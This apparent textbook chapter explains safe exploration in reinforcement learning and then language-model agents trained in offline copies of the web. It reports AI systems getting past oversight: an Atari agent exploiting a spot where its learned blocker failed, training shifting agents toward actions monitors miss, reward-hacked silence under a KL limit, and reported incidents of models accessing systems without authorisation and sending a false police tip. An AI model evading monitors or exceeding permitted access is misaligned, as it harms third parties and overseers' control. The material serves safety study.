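so heavy humming keeps growing while f is above 0.5. The reward is 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)², and anything below −1 is fatal. With f at 0.9 and h at 3, the reward is a comfortable 2.9. But even if the agent cuts the fuel at every step from then on, the humming passes 12 within three steps and the reward drops to −3.6.

The agent avoids such states using a backup policy and a safety function. The backup policy for the turbine raises the fuel if it is at or below 0.4 and lowers it otherwise, so the humming dies down. The safety function estimates the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took a given action and then followed the backup policy. The agent tries the action only if this estimate is high enough. Because the function learns from data collected during exploration, it is least reliable in unfamiliar states. The agent therefore explores outward gradually, first trying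 every action that seems safe in the starting state, then doing the same in the states those actions led to, and so on.

If a plant has no safe controller, the agent can learn a backup policy by valuing each action at

Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min(r, max Q(s′, a′))

A backup policy can be judged by the worst single reward still to come. An ordinary value adds up the rewards, so many good steps could make up for a disastrous one. Hans and colleagues learned such a backup policy from 324 recorded steps of a teacher running a turbine. Exploration was safe with both this policy and the other backup policy, but the learned one was worse at avoiding low rewards, so the safety function rejected more actions and the agent explored a smaller area. In both cases, the data were still good enough for one learning method to find the best possible policy.

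### Moves that the agent can undo

An agent without a backup controller can still limit itself to moves from which it can return. Moldovan and Abbeel demonstrated this in a grid where every square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can step down any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees only the heights of neighbouring squares. It moves only if the squares it has already seen contain a guaranteed way back.

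Suppose the agent stands at height 4 next to a square of height 2. If it stepped down, it could not climb straight back up, so it doesn't step down until it finds a square of height 3 that connects the two. In the tests, an optimistic R-max agent stepped down to collect its bonus for new squares and got trapped. The cautious agent uncovered the whole region from which it could return.

When the agent is unsure how its surroundings work, the designer can require a minimum probability of being able to return. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that restricting exploration to the full set of policies that meet this requirement is NP-hard. Their practical algorithm considers only some of the safe policies, so it may explore less than it safely could.

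An exploring agent needs to check both that a state is safe and that it can return from there. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* tested these checks on a simulated Mars rover. One version checked only whether the rover could return. According to its model, the rover could reach every state, so the check ruled nothing out, including dangerous terrain. Another version checked only whether each state was safe, and the rover soon got stuck in a place with no safe path to its next target. The full method checked both and explored over 80% of the area the rover could safely reach.

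The check also covers only what the agent's state description includes. If a robot's state contains only its own position, it will treat knocking over a vase as reversible, because it can still drive back to its starting point.

### How a safe set grows

The safe set contains the states that the agent has certified as safe and recoverable. It starts with a few states that the designer knows to be safe, and every new measurement can add more. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, describe the process for a rover that knows where each move will take it but not how steep the ground is:

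1. The rover calculates a range of plausible steepness for every cell of its map. If a cell in the safe set is well below the limit even at the top of its range, the rover can certify nearby cells as well.
2. It keeps a new cell only if it can get there from the present safe set and back again without leaving certified ground.
3. It looks for cells at the edge, from which a single move leads to a cell that might be safe but is not yet certified.
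4. It drives to the edge cell with the widest range, staying on certified ground, and takes measurements.
5. It updates the ranges and starts again. Once all the ranges in the safe set are narrow enough, it stops expanding the set and looks for the most rewarding policy inside it.

The first step requires a limit on how quickly the ground can change. If u is the highest plausible steepness of a certified cell, the rover can certify another cell at a distance of x if

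u + Lx ≤ limit

where L is the most that steepness can change from one cell to the next. In one test, the limit was a slope of 29°, which is a steepness of 0.554, and L was 0.08. Suppose the rover estimates a cell's steepness as 0.30, give or take 0.14. The highest plausible value is 0.44, so the next cell is at most 0.52 and the rover can certify it. Two cells away, the steepness could be 0.60, which is too much. After more measurements, the estimate is 0.29, give or take 0.09. The cell two steps away is now at most 0.54, and the rover can certify it without having been there.

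Earlier methods calculated the ranges with Gaussian processes. The time each update takes grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so an update with ten times as many measurements takes about a thousand times as long. Murali and colleagues use a weighted average of nearby measurements instead. The rover stores running totals for each cell, and a new measurement changes only the totals of the cells around it, so an update takes the same time however long the rover has been exploring.

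The paper compares the two methods on a map of real Martian terrain. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing with the new method and 10.73 seconds with the older one. The new method never entered a cell that was too steep, while the older one did so once. The paper also reports that the new method certified 1,979 cells, nearly three times as many as the older one. That figure cannot be right for the map described, which has 40 × 40 = 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe. The faster method also needs more measurements, so it suits a rover with a slow processor but is a poor choice if each measurement is risky or uses a lot of resources.

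### When the agent does not know where its actions lead

The rover knew the result of every move, but the agent in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* has to learn this too. For each state and action, the agent keeps a list of every next state it considers possible. It then finds the largest feasible zone, a set of states and actions within which it could stay safe forever, whichever of those next states occurs.

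Inside the zone, the agent can try everything and learn the exact results. These results also rule out some possibilities outside the zone, because similar actions in similar states must have similar results. If L is 2 and a certain push moves a cart to position 10, a push that differs by 0.1 must leave the cart between 9.8 and 10.2. With shorter lists, the agent can certify a larger zone, which gives it more data. The process ends when neither the zone nor the lists change. The paper proves that some assumption like this one about similarity is unavoidable, because all the data come from inside the zone, and the zone could never grow if the agent learned nothing from them about the outside.

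The method violated no constraints in three small simulated tasks, but the share of the true feasible zone it found varied widely. It found about 96% for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle and only 52% for a pendulum. In the third task, the agent had to keep an object within bounds by speeding it up or slowing it down. With the correct L of 1.73, the method found the whole zone in eight rounds. With L set to 1.90 it needed ten rounds, and at 2.00 it got stuck after finding about 1% of the zone.

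A designer who guesses L a little too high may therefore get an agent that hardly explores. The paper suggests starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent makes reasonable progress, but never below the true value. A designer who doesn't know the true value can't be sure when to stop. Estimating L from recorded data helps, though the data may not include the places where results change most abruptly.

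The method also requires a lot of computation. Finding the shortest lists exactly is NP-hard, and the approximate method's running time grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. The paper suggests that neural networks could represent the zone and the lists in larger problems, but does not test this.

### SOOPER's switching rule

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, uses the safe but mediocre policy it starts with as its backup, and it does not need a map of safe states. The designer sets a safety budget d for the total discounted cost of an episode. As the agent explores, it tracks how much of the budget it has used.

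Before each action, the agent forecasts what the rest of the episode would cost if it took that action and then followed the backup policy. The forecast has to be pessimistic, but searching for the worst plausible model at every step would take too long. SOOPER uses its average model instead and, like SPiDR, adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost:

Q(s, a) = expected discounted sum of (c + λu)

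Here c is the predicted cost of a step and u is the model's uncertainty about where the step leads. If the weight λ is large enough, the forecast is at least as high as the cost under the worst plausible model. At step t, the agent carries out its own action if

cost so far + γᵗQ(s, a) < d

Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

Suppose the budget is 25 and all costs are already discounted. The agent has spent 12 and forecasts another 9 for its next action and everything after it. The total of 21 is within the budget, so it continues exploring. The action costs 2, which brings its spending to 14. The agent then proposes an action with a forecast of 12, again including everything after it. The total of 26 would exceed the budget, so the backup policy takes over.

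This is still in time, because the earlier forecast of 9 already included the backup policy taking over straight after that action. With 2 of the 9 used, the backup policy should need about 7 more on average, for a total of 21. The agent can therefore visit states that the backup policy would have avoided, as long as the backup policy can still finish the episode from there within the budget.

### Exploring inside the model

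SOOPER does most of its risky learning in a model of the environment, which it updates after every real episode. Inside the model, no safety budget limits what the agent can try, but the simulated episode ends as soon as the agent proposes an action that would trigger the backup policy in reality. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the backup policy would earn from that point on.

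For example, suppose a direct route earns 12 points before the backup policy has to take over, and the backup policy would then earn at least 10. The model uses 10 as the final reward, so the route is worth 22, ignoring discounting. If the agent can find a route that earns 30 without triggering the backup policy, it will prefer that one. If the final reward were 40, the agent would trigger the backup policy on purpose, and if it were −100, the agent would stay well away from any state where the backup policy might take over. Earlier methods left the final reward for the designer to tune. SOOPER calculates it from what the backup policy can earn, which keeps agents from crashing just to end the episode.

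The agent also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Uncertainty therefore makes an action more attractive in the model but harder to approve in the real world. Many earlier algorithms expand the safe set without regard to reward before they start on the task, so they may perform very badly during that expansion. SOOPER expands the safe set while working on the task, so its guarantee can cover performance during learning as well as at the end.

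### What the tests and the guarantee cover

The researchers first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a robot that had to reach a goal without hitting vases. They trained the backup policies under altered physics and then let the agents learn under the original physics, with five training runs per task. In all five tasks, SOOPER stayed within its cost limits throughout learning and performed about as well as, or better than, any other method that also stayed within them. The agent handed over to the backup policy less and less often as it learned. In a version whose simulated episodes did not end at a handover, costs remained high because the agent could not learn which of its actions caused handovers.

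A backup policy trained on a similar task is also more useful than one that only stops the robot. In another test, with a goal half the usual size, SOOPER started from a policy trained on the larger goal and learned much faster than an agent whose backup policy only braked, though braking was also safe. Agents that learned their own policy from scratch had not mastered the task after 200 episodes, even with a backup policy to keep them safe.

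The team then trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while the agent sent commands 60 times a second. The backup policy came from a simulator. Over five training runs, the car eventually earned about twice as much reward as the backup policy, and it kept to the cost limit throughout learning. The experiment was similarly successful when the team repeated it with a backup policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving. As in Vignola and colleagues' test with a similar car, the limit allowed light contact with the tyres.

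The mathematical guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The environment changes smoothly, random disturbances follow a normal distribution, and the designer knows limits on how complicated the environment can be.
- The true environment always lies within the model's range of uncertainty.
- The backup policy meets the budget under every model considered possible at the start. It also has to be at least as safe as the best permitted policy from every state, including states it would never have entered by itself.
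- Each episode ends with a reset.

Even when all of these hold, the guarantee limits only the average discounted cost, so a single episode can still be terrible. The paper lists limits on particular states and learning without resets as problems for future work.

In practice, SOOPER uses a group of neural networks and treats their disagreement as the uncertainty. The theorem's value for λ would also be very strict. For a state described by four numbers, with γ = 0.99, costs of at most 1 per step, random disturbances of size 0.1 and a typical confidence setting of 2, λ is about 5,900. An uncertainty of 0.01 would then add 59 to the forecast for a single step, more than twice the whole budget in the example above. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the practical version than the theorem is. SOOPER also stayed safe in tests with disturbances that broke the assumption of normally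 distributed noise.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

The agent can also rely on a person to recognise danger, as in the theory of asking a mentor. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this with three Atari games. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over for the rest of training.

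The researchers defined a catastrophe for each game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting one's own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level. Without supervision, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker supervised them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but never reached zero.

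In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by playing the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike the rest of the game, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to intervene. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

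Agents find a blocker's mistakes much as they find a simulator's, by trying many actions and repeating whatever earns reward. A blocker that looks reliable early in training can therefore fail later, once the agent behaves differently.

The Blocker also has to stay in place permanently. Agents that received a very large penalty for catastrophes but could still cause them never completely stopped causing them. Even after mastering Pong, the supervised agent attempted a catastrophe about once every hundred episodes. The probability its network assigned to a catastrophic action kept changing, ranging from one in a billion to 0.3, which is the same forgetting that intrinsic fear was meant to prevent. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off both learning and random choice.

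### The hours of supervision

Saunders and colleagues estimated the labour as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts, so collecting them took about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about once every 100,000 observations. If it had attempted them that rarely from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. An agent that is already fairly safe can therefore need far more human supervision before a network can take over.

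Other games would be harder still. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall off, and a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the agent could deliberately seek out catastrophes while someone is there to block them, or that the person could rest until the agent nears something unfamiliar. The second idea works only if the program that calls the person back never misses a new danger.

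In these tests, a person could prevent every catastrophe at the last moment. To prevent a car crash, an overseer would often have to step in before the car was going too fast to stop, which takes a much better understanding of the task.

### Learned critics and proven shields

An agent can also learn from its own failures which actions are dangerous. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a network, called a critic, to overestimate the probability of failure. The agent draws an action from its policy, and the critic estimates the probability that the action will lead to failure. If the estimate is above a threshold, the agent draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

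The threshold is (1 − γ) times the difference between the permitted failure rate and the recent one. With γ = 0.99, a permitted rate of 5% and a recent rate of 3%, an action passes only if its estimated risk is at most 0.0002. In five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced failures during training by up to half compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. But like intrinsic fear, it learns about danger only from failures, so it cannot avoid them altogether, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge.

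A shield replaces the learned estimate with a proof. The designer writes down a rule and a model of how the environment can behave, and a program works out which actions could ever lead to a violation. Consider a cart that can change its speed by 1 at each step and then moves that many cells. At a speed of 3, it needs at least 3 cells to stop, because it moves 2 cells on the first braking step and 1 on the next. If only 2 free cells remain before a wall, it cannot avoid crashing. The program forbids every action that leads to this state, then every action that leads to a state with no permitted actions left, and so on until nothing changes. During learning, the agent can take any action that the shield has not forbidden.

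In the model, the cart can never hit the wall, however badly the agent behaves. If the real brakes are weaker than in the model, the proof no longer applies. Designers can leave a margin for this, but *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* notes that hand-written limits in safety filters are usually too strict and leave the agent very little room to explore.

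### When the best policy lies outside the safe set

An agent that only expands the area it can certify as safe, beginning from where it started, may never find the best policy. Suppose a rover is on one of two safe plateaus, connected by a ridge that is safe but too narrow to certify with the rover's measurements. The rover will explore the first plateau completely and never reach the second, even if everything valuable is there. Someone would have to restart it on the second plateau or give it better information about the ridge.

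Requiring a way back also excludes useful irreversible actions, such as cutting metal or sending a parcel. Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the agent can reach its goal and return to its starting point, which is reasonable for a search robot. For a machine that has to cut metal, the designer needs to specify which permanent changes are acceptable and apply the requirement to everything else.

If the agent overestimates its uncertainty, the safe set stops growing, and the designer can see that something is wrong because the agent hardly moves. But good progress doesn't show that the estimates are right, because an agent that underestimates its uncertainty seems to explore especially well until it enters a state it should not have certified as safe.

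### When stopping is not safe

Some machines have no simple backup. A drone that switches off its motors falls, and a pole on a cart tips over if the cart stands still. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, studied both cases in simulation. They first trained a policy only to avoid failure, starting it from many situations. A second policy then learned to reach goals throughout the space, and the first took over whenever the risk became too high.

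The method relies on balance working much the same way everywhere. Hikers can explore unfamiliar country fairly safely because they already know how not to fall over. To judge the risk, the program estimates how many steps the safety policy would need to regain a stable position and how close the agent would come to failure. It considers the worst outcomes, for example the worst tenth, instead of the average. The method needs both measures because a network that had learned only the number of steps tended to give low estimates for states from which the agent could not recover.

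The agents explored much of the space and made far fewer mistakes than ordinary agents learning to reach goals. But this kind of safety policy is only as general as the skill it has learned. A drone that has learned to stay in the air in still conditions may not be able to do so in a strong downdraught. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee, because one would require strong assumptions about the environment and a nearly perfect safety policy.

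## Training language-model agents in offline copies of the web and of software

A language-model agent can also reach a point where stopping does not help. Some of the text it writes consists of commands to tools, which are programs that search the web, run code, fill in forms or send messages. If the agent deletes a file on its own machine, the designer can restore the machine from a saved copy, but the agent cannot take back a false report it has sent to a stranger.

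### How a language model explores

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the draws are random, the model can attempt the same task differently each time, so it explores without added noise.

A typical round of training has four steps:

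1. The model attempts a task N times, using its tools along the way.
2. A program or a reward model gives each attempt i a score Rᵢ.
3. The algorithm calculates the average score of the N attempts, R̄.
4. It adjusts the model to make attempts that scored above the average more likely and the others less likely.

The adjustment follows the direction

(1/N) Σ (Rᵢ − R̄) ∇ log π(attempt i)

If two of eight attempts find the right answer and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average score is 0.25. Each success then has a weight of 0.75, and each failure has −0.25.

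Like other agents that explore coherently, a language model can sample an unusual idea early in an attempt and follow it for hundreds of steps, far from what the designer intended.

Rare behaviour also turns up in training because the model makes so many attempts. Suppose it takes a forbidden shortcut in one attempt out of 10,000. With 5,000 tasks and 64 attempts at each, it will take the shortcut about 32 times. If the shortcut succeeds on a hard task where the other 63 attempts fail, that attempt gets a weight of 63/64, and the algorithm makes the shortcut more likely next time.

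### When the tools reach real systems

The score usually depends on the result. An agent that has to find an obscure fact scores 1 whether it reads the fact on a public page or gets it from a database it had no permission to open. The reward doesn't account for the harm to the database's owner. Resetting the agent's machine before the next attempt does not repair the database, so each of the 32 shortcuts would be a real intrusion.

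Such harm became public in 2026. Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) that agents OpenAI was testing had taken unauthorised actions across the internet. These actions affected the AI company Hugging Face, government websites in the United States and Australia, and ChatGPT users whose private images leaked. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

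### The move offline

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in late July and tightened its controls, but on 20 September a model in training again reached the live internet, which it was not supposed to access. OpenAI then stopped its most advanced training for another 11 days, until 1 October. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, the company has since moved all training of its most advanced models to a stored copy of the web, which the models can search and browse.

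OpenAI's stated reason was that alignment research, monitoring systems and the security of the internet's infrastructure are not yet good enough for this kind of training to run online. The rule is meant to remain in place until better safeguards exist. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, adds that models in development may not have finished their safety training. The designer therefore cannot yet rely on the learned policy to protect bystanders.

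Anthropic ended live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October. That day, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases that the company considered much less severe than the earlier ones, with minimal real-world impact. In one, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). The news report also says that Anthropic does not yet consider its alignment training sufficient for skills such as search and computer use, and will keep evaluations offline until it is confident that it can control its agents.

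An evaluation does not change the model, but the agent still tries actions whose results it does not know. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately turned internet access on and left the model's usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer provides live internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

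These decisions resemble a designer's choice to have a robot practise in simulation, but the separation from the real world is less complete. A simulated car cannot hit a real pedestrian, whereas a language model that practises in a stored copy of the web still runs on real computers. OpenAI acknowledges that full isolation is not yet possible because its tests need some outside connections to run and to be monitored. Constantin reports that OpenAI also expects future models to find flaws that it does not know about. A designer therefore still has a reason to make harmful actions unattractive in the objective.

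### Building websites, tools and users

A stored web consists of saved pages and a search index. The agent sends its usual search requests, and a program answers them from the index. This is enough for tasks that only involve reading. To practise buying, booking or posting, the agent needs a site that responds, so the designer must run a working imitation with invented accounts and its own database. After each attempt, a program restores the database to its starting state.

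| Part | What can replace it in training | What the replacement can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Saved pages with a search index | Missing pages and anything that happened later |
| A shop or forum | A working imitation with invented accounts | Fraud checks, outages and other customers |
| A software project | A copy of the code with its automatic tests | The people who review and use the code |
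| A paid or risky tool | A program or language model that returns plausible replies | Errors that the real tool would return |
| A user | A language model with a goal and some private facts | Impatience, confusion and changes of mind |

To simulate a user, the designer might describe a person who wants to change a flight and will give the booking number only if asked. A second language model plays this person, and at the end a program checks whether the agent changed the right booking.

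The database also makes side effects easy to measure. Suppose the task is to cancel order 12. The program compares the database before and after the attempt, and gives a score of 1 if the cancellation of order 12 is the only change. If the agent also cancelled order 13, the program can detect that and lower the score. On a real site, the designer might not learn about order 13 until the customer complained.

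Using a language model to generate tool replies takes less work than building an imitation of every tool, but the replies can contradict each other. The model may list a file in one reply and report it missing in the next. It may also accept a badly formed request that the real tool would reject, so the agent practises a mistake.

### What a frozen copy cannot teach

Skills learned from simulated tools transfer to real ones only to the extent that the simulated replies resemble real replies. A fixed copy of the web encourages the kind of shortcut *VideoResearchAgent* warned of, because the same query always returns the same pages. The agent can learn that a certain site appears first in the results and is always right, instead of learning to check the site's information.

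Missing pages can also lead training to discourage sensible searches. If the copy contains 95% of the pages an agent might need, and a task takes ten of them, all ten are available only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). In the other 40% of attempts, a search that would have worked on the live web can fail, and training then makes that search less likely. A designer can avoid some of this by choosing only tasks that the agent can complete using the copy, but those tasks give the agent no practice in recognising when information is unavailable or out of date.

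In an offline copy of the web, there is also nobody to reply to the agent's messages, object to its careless edits, or block it for sending too many requests. If messages and form submissions have no effect in the copy, they also carry no penalty, and the agent may learn to submit forms just to see what comes next. As with simulated crashes, the penalty for submitting a form in the copy should match what the same submission would deserve on the live web.

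Attackers on the live web change their methods when old ones stop working. The designer can include known attacks in the offline copy, but an agent trained on it has never faced an opponent who adapts. Updating the copy every month would add newer pages but would not solve this problem.

### Penalties for leaving the task

In August 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI would also improve its reward models to discourage its language models from launching cyberattacks.

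A penalty for out-of-scope actions works only if something detects them, so p in the rule pC > b is now the chance of detection instead of the chance of a catastrophe. If a shortcut raises the score by 1 and a monitor catches a tenth of the cases, the penalty C has to be above 10. Uneven detection is worse. If the monitor always catches one version of the shortcut and never catches another, a penalty of any size makes the first version less likely, but the second still earns the full score, so training shifts the agent towards what the monitor misses. The Atari agent learned in the same way when it found a corner of the screen where its blocker failed to intervene.

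False alarms put an upper limit on the penalty. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of legitimate actions and an attempt consists of 50 actions, about 64% of honest attempts receive at least one penalty. With C above 10, the agent would do better not to attempt the task.

Both problems are smaller in an offline copy, where the designer controls every system and can record every request. For example, the designer can include a database that the agent has no permission to open and penalise every attempt to open it, even if the attempt fails. This follows Barrington's advice to penalise the risk as well as the harm. But such a penalty covers only the actions that the designer anticipated.

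### A charge for straying from the original model

Another addition to the objective does not require a list of forbidden actions. Before reinforcement learning starts, the language model has learned to predict text that people wrote, so most of what it does resembles what people do. The designer can charge the agent for moving away from this original model, π₀. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

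KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The sum covers every transcript y that the agent might write. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An agent that always writes something the original model would write once in 1,000 attempts has a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The agent then maximises

E(R) − λ KL(π‖π₀)

where λ is now the price of one nat. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each transcript by e^(R/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1:

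π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(R(y)/λ)

Suppose the original model solves a task honestly in 10% of attempts and takes a forbidden shortcut in 0.01%, and both score 1. The formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so honest solutions stay 1,000 times as common as the shortcut for any λ, and the KL penalty works well. Now suppose only the shortcut solves the task and everything else scores 0. With λ = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the agent takes the shortcut in 69% of attempts. With λ = 0.2, it does so in only 1.5%. The penalty therefore restrains the agent least when the task is too hard for honest methods and λ is small.

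The designer can also limit the total divergence, as with a safety budget. With a limit of 10 nats, an agent can make a behaviour certain only if the original model shows it in at least one in 22,026 attempts. But it can make a one-in-a-billion behaviour occur in slightly more than half of its attempts.

KL has an advantage over simpler measures of distance because limiting it rules out any action to which the original model gives zero probability. An agent that might take such an action has an infinite divergence. By contrast, a 5% limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability the agent has moved from some actions to others, lets the agent move 5% of its probability to an action that the original model would never take. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under a total variation limit, the only actions that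 become more likely are those that maximise the written reward, which are the ones to worry about if the reward is wrong.

### Why the charge can fail in new situations

The same paper argues that the KL penalty is unreliable too, because the original model only imitates people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the model has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.5%. The KL divergence of the people from the model is only 0.005 nats. An agent that matches the model exactly, and so takes the action 0.5% of the time, has a KL penalty of zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

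Cohen and colleagues proved a stronger result for an ideal imitator. It considers every program that could describe how people act, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that predicts people well. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until some event E that has never happened, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward.
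2. The second program needs Δ more bits than the first, to describe E, the reward and a search for good plans. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data about people changes the ratio of their weights.
4. Once E happens, an agent that switches to the plan in the second program pays at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, in total, however long it continues.

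For example, suppose Δ is 1,000 bits, so the switch uses at most 693 nats. A limit of 0.01 nats per token, which a designer may consider strict, allows 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens, more than the switch needs. For an agent that has practised on a stored copy of the web, E could simply be the first page dated later than the copy.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids new events because it cannot rule out that they would end all reward. The imitator also cannot rule out that people would behave very differently after such an event, but this uncertainty can allow a reward-seeking agent to behave very differently too.

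More data from people helps very little. It affects the limit on the cost only through E, by making simple events that have never happened rarer. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

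The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run. Δ includes the length of a number calculated from the imitator's predictions, and that length is hard to estimate. If nearly maximal reward is harmful, the theorem shows that a harmful policy can fit within the limit, but it does not show that a particular training run will find one.

### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student, and it was also the original model that the agent was supposed to stay close to. After each of the student's replies, another network scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

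The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, as developers commonly do, but could not find a good value. Once the agent had discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a set total, which was 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

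With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many fit into one conversation. The agent used much of its allowance on the first few silences. After that, the original model assigned a high probability to continued silence, so each further empty turn used very little of the allowance. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it could not stay completely silent, but it used almost the whole allowance to move towards silence.

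A limit of 10 nats should prevent the agent from always doing something that normally happens in fewer than about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you." The agent therefore probably differed much more from real human behaviour than from the model of it.

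When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total divergence allowance, the share of empty turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, even though the divergence per token fell. The researchers concluded that developers should monitor the total divergence rather than the average per token.

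The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple, and the original model did not readily rule it out, as the argument predicts. But the simplicity of silence does not come from earning the most reward, so the experiment did not test the claim that the best policies are usually simple. The result also depends on the simulated student, which kept answering silence with more silence, whereas a real student would probably have asked what was wrong or left.

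### An imitator that leaves room for doubt

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the original model with a more cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had designed in 2022. It keeps several plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example:

| Action | First model | Second model | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
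| Open a public page | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ask the user | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Open a private database | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.90 because the imitator asks a person for help with probability 0.10. An ordinary average of the two models would give opening the private database a probability of about 0.01, which an agent could raise. The cautious imitator gives it a probability of zero, so no agent with a finite divergence from the cautious imitator can open the database.

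The cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do, provided the true model of the people is among the models it keeps. Any limit on divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the people. The designer can make the true model as likely as desired to stay in the set by lowering the weight a model needs to be kept. With more models in the set, they give different predictions more often, so the agent asks for more help, although the probability of asking still goes to zero over time.

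Nobody knows how to build this imitator for a large language model. Training several ordinary models and taking the lowest probability that any of them assigns might approximate it, but the models can share mistakes, as ensembles of reward models do. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this approximation where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. Even a perfect imitator would limit the agent, because staying close to what people might do rules out some useful plans that no person would think of.

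## Testing whether exploration was safe

A test of the finished policy cannot show whether the agent learned safely. The Q-learning agent on the cliff never falls once a designer turns off its random moves, but it would have fallen about 220 times in a thousand training walks along the edge. A reviewer needs a record of what happened throughout training to judge the exploration.

### What to record

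Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, recommended the cost rate, which is the total training cost divided by the number of steps. It includes harm that stays within the safety budget, and it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. However, safe steps later in a long run lower the rate and can obscure early harm. If an agent takes 5,000 unsafe steps in its first 100,000 and none afterwards, its cost rate falls from 5% at 100,000 steps to 0.5% at a million, although the total harm is the same.

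The cost rate also treats steady costs and wild swings alike, as Ray and colleagues acknowledged. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks, therefore measured the average excess over the budget d, as a share of the budget:

average of max(c − d, 0) / d

where c is the cost of an episode at a given point in training. The table applies both measures, episode by episode, to three imaginary agents. Each trains for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps with a budget of 25 per episode.

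| Costs during training | Cost rate | Average excess | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in every episode | 0.025 | 0 | 25 |
| 0 and 50 in turn | 0.025 | 0.5 | 50 |
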